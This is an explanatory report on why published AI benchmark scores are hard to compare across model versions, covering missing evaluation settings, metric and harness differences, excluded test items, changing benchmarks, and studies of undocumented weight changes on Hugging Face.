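Settings missing from a record may also have been published elsewhere. The audit takes its results from Every Eval Ever, a shared database that volunteers fill partly by converting leaderboards and logs. In one of the paper's examples, the record for a GPT-4o result from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, comes from a summary file and lists the harness version as "unknown". HELM also publishes detailed logs for some of its tests, which might contain more information. So the 96.5% measures how often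 settings are missing from the record that contains the score, which is what matters to someone comparing numbers in a table, but it probably overstates how often they are unavailable anywhere.

Developers leave more of the basic settings blank than outside testers do. The database had both first-party and third-party scores for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, 16.6% of the basic settings were filled in for the third-party records, compared with 0.0% for the first-party records.

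Batzner and colleagues, who run the Every Eval Ever database, published completion rates for more of its fields in 2026. The table shows the average across its 31 source formats, with each format counting equally.

| Field | Average completion |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source or dataset | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
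| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

These averages make the typical record look more complete than it is. The inference platform is filled in 27% of the time when each format counts equally, but it is missing or "unknown" in over 98% of individual results. One source, the research-paper site alphaXiv, supplied 71% of the results, so a few formats with more complete records can raise the average without changing what a reader usually finds. This may help explain why the temperature appears 23% of the time here but only about 6% of the time in the Evaluation Cards audit, although the two also cover different sets of results.

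Missing metric identifiers may be the most serious gap for comparing versions. On average, nearly a quarter of the results in a format don't have one. Even a full column can be misleading, since every result has a model name, but "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appear as separate entries among the 25 most tested models, with about 600 results each.

### Why benchmark documentation looks only 10.7% complete

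The median benchmark in the Evaluation Cards audit has a completeness score of 10.7%, or 3 of 28 fields. Most of the shortfall arises because the audit lacked descriptions for many benchmarks, not because their makers document almost nothing. The audit takes its descriptions from a tool that uses a language model to write them from papers and repositories, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description. The median therefore falls among the two-thirds without one.

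Of the 118 benchmarks in GPT-5's profile, the 64 with a matching description scored 93%, and the rest scored 11%. The highest possible score was 93% because two of the 28 fields were blank for every benchmark in the audit. A benchmark with a thorough paper can score 11% just because the tool hasn't described it yet. Someone who relies on the Evaluation Cards site will still find little about most benchmarks, but the 10.7% doesn't measure how well their creators documented them.

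### How often do two reports of the same score disagree?

For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published a score. If that score is wrong or came from an unusual setup, readers have no second result to compare it with. The score often comes from a third party rather than the model's developer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, 95.5% of the models had only third-party results.

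First-party scores with no outside check were most common on benchmarks for agents (15.1%) and least common on safety benchmarks (0.8%). The safety figure may be low largely because of the sample, since the 27 source organisations that Batzner and colleagues list do not include Anthropic or OpenAI. Other sites in the database may repeat some of the two companies' figures, but the audit probably omits most of the safety tests in the two companies' system cards.

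About 900 pairs had scores from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues found a gap above the 5% threshold in 7.2% of them, but most of these pairs apparently had no scores that the software could compare. In the 181 groups where several organisations reported scores on the same metric, the gap exceeded the threshold in 94 (51.9%). For example, GPT-5's published scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%.

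The same threshold applies to every benchmark, whatever its size. On a 30-question test, a difference of two answers crosses it, which could easily happen by chance when someone reruns a model. On a 5,000-question test, the difference must be more than 250 answers. The rule can also miss differences that matter. If one organisation reports 92% and another 96%, the second measured half the error rate of the first, but the software doesn't flag the gap.

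Some of the disagreements may come from mistaken matches. In a hand check of 200 names of each kind, the researchers' software had correctly matched 98.3% of models, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the software treats two different benchmarks as one, their scores will seem to conflict. One of the paper's examples is doubtful for a similar reason. It gives two MMLU-Pro scores for "Llama 3.2", 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

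The 181 groups aren't a random sample, because several organisations are most likely to test the same model when it is well known, and the database favours large models and English-language benchmarks. Even if the sample were random and every match were correct, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 45% to 59%. For the 98.2% of pairs with a single source, nobody knows how often a second tester would get a different score.

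## How can two scores with the same name measure different things?

Two published scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ and both be correct. A label like "F1" or "MMLU" doesn't specify which questions the evaluator used, how they presented them to the model, or how they turned the answers into one number.

### The averaging rule

Take the comment filter again, this time with 100 test comments, of which 10 are toxic. The model catches 5 of the toxic comments and gets 88 of the 90 harmless ones right, so it makes 5 misses and 2 false alarms. Its F1 for toxic comments is 10/17, or 0.59. The developer can also work out an F1 for harmless comments, by treating those as the ones to catch, and gets 176/183, or 0.96. A card could give any of these four numbers as "F1":

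| Full name | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for the toxic class | 10/17 | 0.59 |
| Macro F1 | Plain average of 0.59 and 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Weighted F1 | Average weighted by class size (10% and 90%) | 0.92 |
| Micro F1 | All decisions pooled, which here equals accuracy | 0.93 |

If version 1's card lists weighted F1 and version 2's lists macro F1, an unchanged model appears to drop from 0.92 to 0.77. The opposite switch is worse because it can hide a failure. A filter that never flags any comment as toxic still has a weighted F1 of 0.85. If version 2 were broken this way and the developer had switched from macro to weighted F1, the cards would show an improvement from 0.77 to 0.85.

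Even "macro F1" has two meanings. Some people first average precision and recall across the two classes, then compute F1 from those averages, which gives 0.78 here. Precision is the share of comments given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of comments deserving a label that get it. A developer could avoid the problem by publishing the four counts (5, 5, 2 and 88), from which a reader can compute accuracy and every version of F1.

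The same ambiguity affects benchmarks with several parts. MMLU covers 57 subjects with different numbers of questions, so an average over subjects differs from an average over questions. ykoreeda reported in *MMLU reproducibility issue* that averaging the subject scores did not reproduce the overall MMLU figure on a Hugging Face leaderboard. The leaderboard's staff replied that they did their own post-processing.

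Two scores with the same name can differ greatly if only one gives partial credit. GDP.pdf is a test of work with long professional documents, in which a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a score of 29.8, apparently the share of tasks on which the answer met every criterion. Its September card instead reported the average share of criteria met, and on that measure Fable 5 scored 82.7% without tools and 87.1% with them. A reader who compared June's 29.8 for Fable 5 with September's 85.4% for Fable 5.1 would think the score had nearly tripled. On the September measure, Fable 5.1 scored 2.7 points higher than Fable 5 without tools and 2.0 points lower with them. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the September card reports that Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without it.

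Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, found that developers frequently leave out the metric, and proposed a short card that names one for each benchmark. Their own sample card, for the language model OLMo 2 7B Instruct, shows that this is harder than it sounds:

- For the reading test DROP, the metric is "F1". On DROP this measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer, which has nothing to do with classes.
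- For a safety score of 80.6 that combines six datasets, the metric is "N.A.".
- For the instruction-following test IFEval, a footnote describes the prompt as "Loose". In IFEval, "loose" is a scoring rule that forgives small formatting differences, so the researchers seem to have mistaken part of the metric for part of the prompt.

### The unit behind a perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. The model reads the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss on that token is minus the logarithm of the probability. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, but the average can be per token or per word:

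perplexity per token = e^(L / T)

perplexity per word = e^(L / W)

Here L is the total loss over the text, T is the number of tokens and W is the number of words. Since L is the same in both lines,

perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^(T / W)

Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both figures come from the same total loss. For OPT-6.7B, an older model, the figures are 10.86 and 12.29. These figures imply that Llama's tokenizer produces about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT's about 1.05. Spreading the loss over more tokens lowers Llama's per-token perplexity. Its perplexity is 50% lower than OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word.

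A developer can therefore lower the perplexity per token by changing the tokenizer between versions, without improving the model's predictions. The table starts from Llama's figures and adds two invented successors, both with a tokenizer that produces 10% more tokens.

| Model | Total loss | Tokens per word | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | L | 1.28 | 5.47 | 8.79 |
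| Version 2, equally good predictions | L | 1.41 | 4.69 | 8.79 |
| Version 2, worse predictions | 1.05 × L | 1.41 | 5.06 | 9.80 |

In the last row, the model has become worse at predicting the text and its perplexity per token has still improved.

Compressed models usually keep the original's tokenizer, so they can be compared with the original in either unit, as long as both scores use the same one. But according to Batzner and colleagues, the scripts released with the compression methods GPTQ and SpinQuant report perplexity per token, while the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program from the nonprofit EleutherAI, reports it per word and per byte. Someone who took the original's score of 5.47 from a GPTQ script and measured a perfect copy with the harness would get 8.79 per word, and might conclude that compression had damaged the model.

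Adding "per token" or "per word" to the card would prevent this mistake. If the developer also gives the number of tokens and words, a reader can convert one figure to the other. If the tokenizer has changed, a reader can compare the versions only by their per-word or per-byte figures.

### How the harness asks and marks the questions

LLaMA 65B's two conflicting MMLU scores came to light in 2023, when users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared the harnesses in detail. Each MMLU question has four options, and three groups had written code for asking and marking them: the Berkeley team that created the benchmark, Stanford's HELM project, and EleutherAI, whose harness the leaderboard used. All three put five solved examples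 before each question. The wording of their prompts differs only in details, such as whether "Choices:" comes before the options. They differ more in what they count as a correct answer:

| Code | What counts as correct | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B | GPT-NeoX 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Berkeley) | The right letter is more probable than the other three | 63.6 | 55.8 | 26.2 |
| HELM | The model writes the right letter | 63.7 | 57.1 | 25.6 |
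| EleutherAI harness, January 2023 | The right answer's letter and full text are more probable than the other three | 48.8 | 52.7 | 33.3 |

Hugging Face illustrates the first two rules with a model whose most likely next word is "Zygote", which isn't an option. The original code can still mark the model correct, because it compares only the four letters, but HELM would give it no credit. The EleutherAI rule adds up the log probabilities of every token in an answer. This puts long answers at a disadvantage unless the evaluator divides by the length, another choice that a card could leave out.

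Hugging Face didn't vary the wording and the marking separately, so its results don't show how much each contributed. No fixed correction will convert one kind of score into another, because the EleutherAI code scored LLaMA 65B 14.8 points lower than the original code did, but GPT-NeoX 20B 7.1 points higher. It also ranked Falcon 40B above LLaMA 65B, while the other two programs ranked it well below. If version 1's score came from one program and version 2's from another, even the direction of the change could be wrong.

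A card could accurately report the same model's 5-shot MMLU score as either 48.8 or 63.7. Naming the harness would help, but harnesses change. While Hugging Face was investigating, volunteers rewrote EleutherAI's MMLU code to match the original, and the leaderboard began rerunning all its models. From then on, "LM Evaluation Harness" could mean either method. Hugging Face avoided this ambiguity by giving the commit of the harness it had used, and a model card can do the same.

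An evaluator can also publish every prompt and answer behind its scores, as Stanford CRFM did when it tested the major models for *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). It used the same five examples per subject for all models and the same prompts for all except Claude. Because the raw prompts are available, a reader can see how Claude's differed.

When answers are free text, another language model often grades them, and the choice of grader can change the score. In *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), OpenAI replaced the default grader for MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, with o3-mini because the default, GPT-4o, often graded answers wrongly. OpenAI's results table lists the new grader beside the benchmark's name, so readers can tell that GPT-5's 69.6% isn't comparable with scores graded by GPT-4o.

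Anthropic had to change the grader for DRACO, a test of research reports, because the original one, Gemini 3 Pro, was no longer available. DRACO's creators had found that a different grader could shift scores by 10 to 25 points while leaving the order of the systems the same. So a ranking within one card may be sound even if its scores can't be compared with those in an earlier card. To compare scores across cards, a reader needs the grader's name and version, and preferably its instructions.

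### Which items count

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a real problem in a Python project. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it announced a score of 74.9%, up from 69.1% for its earlier model o3. Further down the page, OpenAI explains that it left out 23 tasks that could not run on its systems, so the score covers only 477 tasks.

The figure can't come from a single run, because 357 solved tasks would be 74.8% of 477 and 358 would be 75.1%. It is presumably an average over several runs, though the announcement doesn't give their number. On average, then, GPT-5 solved about 357.3 tasks. Its score on all 500 depends on how it would have done on the missing 23:

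if it failed them all: 357.3 / 500 = 71.5%

if it solved them all: (357.3 + 23) / 500 = 76.1%

The true effect is probably much smaller than this range suggests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group's page on how it runs the benchmark, describes a similar problem with 16 tasks. On a public leaderboard that uses all 500 tasks, GPT-5 mini scored 59.9%, and without those 16 it would have scored 59.8%. At least one model had solved 11 of the 16 at some point, so they weren't all impossible. OpenAI's list is longer and GPT-5 is a different model, but nothing suggests that the company chose the tasks to raise GPT-5's score.

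The omission matters most when someone compares scores that differ only slightly between documents. Epoch AI notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score covered 489 tasks and later Claude models' scores covered all 500, while its own tests use 484. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If the 80.9% covers all 500 tasks, the gain on the full set was between 4.8 and 9.4 points.

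OpenAI named the 23 missing tasks, so anyone who has another model's item-level results can recompute its score on the same 477. The 5.8-point gain over o3 has a different weakness, because the two models received different prompts. GPT-5's included a short extra instruction to check its solutions thoroughly, which OpenAI says didn't help o3.

### Attempts, tools and effort

A model that gets several tries at a task usually does better than one that gets a single try. If it has probability p of solving the task on each independent attempt, then

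chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 50% chance of solving each task would score 50% with one attempt per task and 97% if the best of five attempts counted. But a model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half would score 50% both ways. Real models are often closer to the second case. Anthropic found that on two-thirds of the 70 research tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a given model succeeds either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. Without results for each task, a reader cannot convert a best-of-five score into a single-attempt score.

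"Five attempts" on a card can also mean that the score is an average of five attempts, which makes it steadier but not higher. Most of the Fable 5.1 scores in Anthropic's September 2026 card are averages over five trials. The developer has to state both the number of attempts and how it combined them.

In ProgramBench, a model rebuilds a program from its compiled file and documentation. In June 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for its older model Opus 4.8, "across 1–5 episodes" of work. The low ends are probably for one episode and the high ends for five, in which case Opus 4.8 with five episodes beats Mythos 5 with one. In September, Anthropic reported a single figure of 87.6% for Fable 5.1, which could be a gain of 3.6 points or a loss of 5.4 compared with June's range for Mythos 5. The right figure to compare it with is the 86.3% that Fable 5 scored when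 Anthropic tested it again for the September card.

Tools can have an even larger effect. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% by looking at the images and 86.2% when it could also crop them and run code. Using several agents instead of one raised Mythos 5's score on BrowseComp, a web search test, from 88.0% to 93.3%. The same table lists the earlier Mythos Preview at 87.9%, with no label for the number of agents. If it used one, Mythos 5's gain with one agent is 0.1 points, but a reader who compared 87.9% with 93.3% would see a gain of 5.4 points.

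More reasoning effort doesn't always raise a score, so when two versions are run at different settings, a reader can't assume the comparison favours the one with more effort. On FrontierCode, which tests whether a model's code changes are ready to merge, Fable 5.1's score peaks at medium effort. Anthropic explains that at higher settings the model more often makes small changes outside the task, which the grader counts as failures. Fable 5's score, by contrast, kept rising with effort. Comparing the two models at medium effort and at maximum effort would therefore give different answers, both of them valid.

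Scores with the same name can differ because of a setting few readers would think to ask about. In June 2026, Anthropic listed a score of 85.4% for Mythos Preview on OSWorld-Verified, a computer-use test, against 85.0% for the newer Mythos 5. In a footnote, Anthropic attributed "changes to the Mythos OSWorld score" to a bug fix in the zoom tool and an increase in the output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Anyone who compared Mythos 5 with a score from before these changes might have mistaken the effect of the zoom fix for an improvement in the model.

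OpenAI's GPT-5 tables show that test settings take little space to report. They list each reasoning model's effort level beside its name, and many benchmarks have a note such as "no tools" or "with python tool only". A card should also give any limits on time and output length, since a model that reaches either limit before finishing usually fails the task.

### Benchmarks that change but keep their names

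Benchmark creators fix mistakes, replace bad questions and update software, often without changing the benchmark's name. A footnote in OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement says the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, differ slightly from those in an earlier blog post because OpenAI had used "a former version" of the test. Readers therefore know not to mix the two sets of scores, but the footnote doesn't identify either version.

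Anthropic's 2026 cards contain several cases of this kind:

- The creators of OSWorld 2.0 revised its tasks in August, and Anthropic reported further mistakes to them. Anthropic tested two older models again on the corrected tasks and told readers that the new results replace the ones in an earlier card.
- Fable 5 scored 72.9% on CursorBench, a coding test, in June's card and 70.5% in September's, both at maximum effort. The September card specifies version 3.2.0 and warns that older scores aren't comparable. Fable 5.1's 73.4% is a gain of 0.5 points over the first figure and 2.9 over the second.
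- CritPt has 71 physics problems, and experts corrected the wording of 31 for Anthropic. The company reports the results under a new name, "CritPT-Corrected", so nobody is likely to confuse them with the old ones.

A third party can also change how it runs a benchmark. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools, environments and token limits in its SWE-bench Verified tests, and scores rose significantly. It labelled the new setup version 2.0.0 and retested key models, and its default chart leaves out the older results. It also keeps a dated changelog that notes whether it expects each change to affect scores. If a card cited "SWE-bench Verified (Epoch AI)" without the version number, readers couldn't tell which setup produced the score.

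The meaning of a high score can change even when the test items stay the same. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Engineers had reviewed 138 of its hardest tasks and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that require a function name not given in the task. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. It also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of the original fixes, which they had apparently seen in training.

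Four months later, Anthropic reported 95.5% for Mythos 5 on the same benchmark. It must have solved at least about 60 of the 82 tasks, even if all its failures were among them. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the published fixes or benefited from later repairs to the benchmark. Anthropic screens for memorised answers, but the score alone doesn't show which explanation is right. To judge a rise on an old public benchmark, a reader would need to know the training cutoff of both model versions and the results of any screening for memorised answers.

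### When the same recipe gives different questions

Following a published evaluation procedure exactly doesn't guarantee the same test. Batzner and colleagues reran HELM's public evaluations of three small models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 benchmarks, for 42 combinations in all. They compared the old and new scores item by item, treating two items as the same only if both the prompt and the correct answer matched. They could match the items in all but three of the 42 combinations, and most of the scores agreed.

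On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, agreement was about 92% for each model. The recipe specifies five answers per question at a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. But the official records contain only one answer per question, and their scores for "exact match" and "exact match@5" are identical, even though "exact match@5" should give credit if any of five answers is right. The new runs kept all five answers, so "exact match@5" was based on one attempt in the official records and five in the new runs.

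The largest disagreement among the matched cases came from Pythia on a set of reasoning puzzles. The official score was zero because every recorded answer was empty. The model had written something each time, but its text started with a line break, which was the recipe's stop signal, so the software discarded the text before marking it. In the new run, the answers weren't empty and some were correct. The official run had apparently used an outside company's servers, while the new one used a local copy of the model. A reader who saw only the averages would have concluded that the model had improved.

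The three cases that Batzner and colleagues couldn't match all involved Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item. The old and new runs each had 1,000 questions, numbered the same way, but none of the questions matched. HELM builds a large table of product pairs and draws 1,000 rows with a fixed random seed, which is supposed to give the same sample every time. But a newer version of pandas, the software that builds the table, orders the rows differently, so the same seed picks different rows. The researchers confirmed this by running the sampling steps with both versions.

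Someone who compared two models' results by question number would have paired unrelated questions without any warning. A model card that listed the benchmark, recipe, seed and number of items would not have revealed the problem. The card would need the version of every software package involved or, more simply, a hash of each prompt and its correct answer beside the score.

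## What do repository histories show about changes between versions?

A repository's history records when a developer replaced a model's weights, so it can reveal changes that the model card doesn't mention. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models. Most had no version number, and more than half of the numbered ones sampled had no earlier or later version to compare with. When the weights differed between two versions, the documentation usually gave no new performance figure.

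The researchers started from the 196,211 language models on the site in March 2024. They kept only those whose settings file or name identified a base model (the original that someone had adapted) and dropped models that need the owner's permission to download, such as Meta's Llama 2. The remaining 52,227 models descend from 299 base models, so the results mostly describe other people's adaptations and compressed copies rather than the big developers' own releases.

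### Version numbers in names

Hugging Face has no separate field for a version number, so developers who want one put it in the repository's name. The researchers' script looked for a "v" followed by a number and found it in 3,471 names, or 6.6%. Two-thirds of these had a whole number such as "v2", which the researchers called a major version, and the rest had a decimal such as "v1.3", which they called a minor version. In ordinary software, a major version may break programs that relied on the old one, while a minor version shouldn't.

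The script misses some versions, such as "ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1", which has no "v" before the number. It also picks up numbers that belong to a different model. For example, the "v0.2" in "Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2-4-bit" is the version of the original Mistral model, not of this compressed copy.

Version numbers are somewhat more common among the models that people build software on. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026) examined 539 models used in other software projects and found some kind of version indicator in the names of 86 (15.9%). Only four model families included more than one version. By comparison, version updates made up 39% of the changes projects made to their ordinary software libraries. The paper cites an earlier finding that only 12% of projects specify which revision of a model they use, so the others can receive new weights under an unchanged name.

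### How often do weights change without a new version number?

Ajibode and colleagues write in their abstract that 40.87% of changes to weights files were missing from version names or documentation. But the counts in the body of the paper show that this figure is the share of all file changes that involved weights files, whether or not anyone documented those changes. Of 1,282,874 file changes, 524,419, or 40.9%, were to weights files.

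The researchers also compare the 524,419 changes with the 3,471 version numbers, and conclude that names reflect fewer than 1% of changes to weights. This comparison exaggerates the problem. A version number covers a whole repository, but the researchers count changes for each file. Developers usually split a large model's weights across several files, so uploading one model in 15 pieces could count as 15 changes. The comparison would also treat a change as undeclared if the developer explained the new weights in the card or a commit message but kept the repository's name.

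The study shows that developers often change weights within a repository. Models whose weights changed at all had an average of 12 such changes. But the study doesn't establish what share of those changes went undocumented.

### Looking for the previous version

To compare versions, Ajibode and colleagues drew a random sample of 330 major and 288 minor versions, then searched each owner's other repositories by hand. For a v1, they looked for v2. For later versions, they looked for the predecessor, or the successor if they couldn't find the predecessor. If neither was available, they accepted any other version of the same model, so some pairs skip a release.

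They found no match for 57% of the major versions and 65% of the minor ones. It would be easy to read this as developers deleting their old models, but there are other explanations:

- Many developers may label a model "v1" and never make another. No comparison is missing in this case, because there is nothing to compare.
- If the number belongs to the base model, as with the compressed copy of Mistral, the person who made the copy may never have copied any other version.
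- A number can cover a whole family. The researchers found no neighbour for "vicuna-33b-v1.3", but its developer also released smaller Vicuna models, and a size that joined the family at version 1.3 would have no predecessor.

Some earlier versions seem to have disappeared, or at least changed names. "text_to_function_v2" had no v1 on the site, although its owner had published ten later releases. About 10% of the 141 major versions that the researchers paired lacked a predecessor. During the study, 95 of the 52,227 repositories (0.2%) became inaccessible, so anyone who depended on one of those models lost access to both the weights and the card.

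### What differed between the paired versions

For each pair, a script compared the base model, the text of the card, and the sizes of the README and weights files. It also compared the sizes of the pointers, small text files that replace the weights in the Git history.

| What differed | Major versions | Minor versions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13% | 0% |
| Size of the weights files | 67% | 48% |
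| Size of the pointers | 50% | 40% |
| Size of the README | 68% | 75% |
| Text of the model card | 71% | 80% |

In the table, major versions were more likely than minor ones to have weights of a different size, and only major versions switched to another base model. Both differences are statistically significant, so a new major version number is some evidence of a bigger change. However, a third of the major versions had weights files of the same size as the adjacent version's. The table therefore only partly supports the researchers' suggestion that developers often choose between a major and a minor number arbitrarily.

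The card's text was the same in 29% of major pairs and 20% of minor pairs. Some of those pairs may have had no card at all, since a third of the models in the study lacked one.

### What the documentation said when the weights changed

Two of the researchers then read the documentation of 71 major and 40 minor pairs in which the weights had changed. They sorted the differences they found into 28 types, from a new licence to a larger batch size. Five of these types concern performance, results or metrics. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/157, so readers can work out the apparent counts.

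| Difference in the documentation | Share of coded changes | Apparent count |
|---|---|---|
| A performance figure rose or fell | 11.46% | 18 |
| A metric was added or deleted | 3.82% | 6 |
| A set of results was added or removed | 2.55% | 4 |
| The model used for comparison changed | 0.64% | 1 |
| Evaluation measures were added or expanded | 0.64% | 1 |

Together these make up 19% of the coded changes, or about 30. Even if each came from a different pair, 81 of the 111 pairs (73%) would still have new weights and no documented change in performance, results or metrics. The counts are approximate because the paper's categories add up to about 104%, but no plausible correction would make these documented changes common.

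Developers added or deleted one metric for every three performance figures that changed. Changes in metrics tended to accompany changes in the dataset and, to a lesser extent, changes in performance. When both the metric and the number change, readers cannot tell from the reported figures whether the new version performs better than the old one.

The paper's table shows no minor versions with a changed performance figure. This may be wrong, because the paper also reports no significant difference between major and minor versions in this category. If about 20 of the 71 major pairs had such changes and none of the 40 minor pairs did, the difference should have been highly significant.

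The weights file of the model Superswallow-70b grew between v0.2 and v0.3, but only the model's name changed in the README. Any scores in the old README would therefore have appeared unchanged in the new one, and a reader couldn't tell whether the developer had tested v0.3 and got identical results or had copied the page.

It isn't clear how the researchers arrived at 71 and 40 pairs. The weights files differed in size in 67% of major pairs and 48% of minor ones, or about 94 and 48 pairs. The figures of 71 and 40 match the shares of pairs with changed pointers, but they could also be the pairs in which both the weights and the documentation changed. In that case the researchers would have left out pairs with new weights and unchanged documentation, and the true record would be worse than the 73% suggests.

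### Why file size misses retraining

The size of a weights file depends mainly on the number of parameters and how many bytes each one takes up. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each needs about 14 gigabytes. If a developer trains it further and saves it in the same format, the parameter values will change but the file size normally won't. Ajibode and colleagues acknowledge that file size can miss changes, and say they used it because computing checksums (short codes derived from a file's contents) for such large files would have taken too long.

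A model card is part of the README, so any change to the card also changes the README. Yet the study's own table, in a small example of the problem, lists changed cards in 71% of major pairs and changed READMEs in only 68%. The study compared cards by their text but READMEs by their size, so it would miss a README edit that kept the file the same length, such as replacing "v0.2" with "v0.3".

File size can also change without an important change to the model. Converting the same weights from four bytes per parameter to two cuts the file size in half, but usually has little effect on the model's answers.

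Detecting a change to a weights file doesn't require downloading the model, because the file's pointer contains its SHA-256 hash, which changes if even one parameter does. The study compared the pointers' sizes, but comparing their contents would have detected any change to the file. An earlier part of the study had used file hashes to count changes within each repository.

Castaño and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much the size test could miss. They opened the weights files for 173 releases of 27 models and compared the names, shapes and data types of the tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights), the total number of parameters and the average values. From one release to the next, developers mostly changed the values and kept the structure, a kind of change that file size doesn't detect. If the pairs in the other study were similar, many of the versions whose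 weights stayed the same size (33% of major versions and 52% of minor ones) had been retrained.

The 27 models aren't typical, though. Each had at least five tagged releases within one repository, while only about 550 of the 380,000 models on the site in November 2023 had any release tags. Developers who tag releases may well work differently from those who start a new repository for each version. The researchers also don't report how many of the releases had new values, only that new values were the main kind of change.

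### Did some releases change only the documentation?

Castaño and colleagues also used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model to sort over 200,000 commits and 1,200 releases by type. It labelled 1,044 of the releases "External Documentation" and 274 "Model Structure". A release can have several labels, so these counts don't show that most releases only update the documentation. A release with new weights and an edited README could count as documentation too.

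The labels also seem to miss changes in the weights. Nearly a third of commits got the label "Output Data", which the study illustrates with the upload of a new weights file, but no release got it. Yet when the researchers opened the weights files of 27 models, the values had usually changed between releases. A release without the label may therefore still contain new weights, and the number of releases that changed only documentation remains unknown.

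The labels also don't show whether anyone updated a score. The researchers gave Gemini each commit's title, its message, the names of the changed files and the differences in the settings files. They left out the differences in the README to avoid making the input much longer. The input therefore showed that a developer had edited the README, but not whether the edit replaced an accuracy figure or fixed a typo.

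Developers often edited the README together with the weights. But documentation also accounted for 40% of the commits made more than a week after the previous one, a larger share than at shorter intervals, so some developers evidently return to the documentation later. Anyone who downloads the model before then may get new weights with an old card.

### When the code and the weights are in different places

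Many developers keep a model's training code on GitHub and its weights on Hugging Face, and the repository on each site has its own README and history. A later study, *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025), compared the two histories for 904 models from 325 families, each with a single GitHub repository. Nearly all the models had at least 10,000 downloads, so this sample is closer to what people use than the earlier sample of 52,227.

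The researchers sorted the families into eight patterns, based on whether GitHub or Hugging Face was active first, how much the activity overlapped and how frequent it was. The most common pattern, which they call "disperse", accounted for 39.4% of families. In this pattern, the two sites were rarely active at the same time, and often one had no activity while work continued on the other. On average, a change on GitHub came 15.82 days before the same kind of change on Hugging Face.

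A model's Hugging Face repository can miss changes made on GitHub, as happened with the Indonesian language model bert-base-indonesian-522M. Its owner created the Hugging Face repository in June 2020 and didn't touch it again until late September. In July and August, the GitHub repository received updates to the model card, corrected model names and a different base model in the code. The owner later copied only some of these changes to Hugging Face, so part of the information there stayed out of date.

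Most of the study's evidence is less direct, because the researchers measured when commits happened, not whether their contents matched. In one of their examples, the owners of Magicoder changed its licence and chat template on Hugging Face in March 2024, and the latest commit on GitHub was a citation update in November. These changes are unrelated, so the eight-month gap doesn't show how long an update took to get from one site to the other. The 15.82-day figure has a similar weakness, because two commits of the same type, one on each site, may also be unrelated.

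For evaluation results, the main risk is that the test changes on GitHub while the score on Hugging Face stays the same. The latest Hugging Face commit for IndoBART, another Indonesian model, dates from June 2022, but the GitHub repository records a change of benchmark version in December 2023. If the card had a score, someone trying to reproduce it with the current code might run a different test. A developer could prevent this by recording the GitHub commit beside the score.

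### Do new releases preserve earlier disclosures?

The studies of Hugging Face mostly cover adaptations by small developers. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) covers better-known model families, including Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and OLMo. Islam and Zaman used technical reports and related official documents to check 41 releases from 17 families against 24 criteria for disclosing how a developer pretrained the model. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text.

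Ten model families had more than one release in the sample, which gave 24 comparisons between one release and the next. The disclosure score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven, so developers don't reliably build on what they disclosed before. DeepSeek's score, for example, was 6 out of 24 for its first three entries, then fell to 5, 4 and 3. The overall split isn't strong evidence of a general decline, because if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would happen about a third of the time.

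A total score can also hide changes in individual disclosures, just as unchanged accuracy can hide negative flips. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 met three criteria that OLMo 2 had missed and lost credit for three others. Llama 3.1 scored two points higher than Llama 2 but lost credit for two criteria. Across all 24 comparisons, there were 28 gains and 38 losses.

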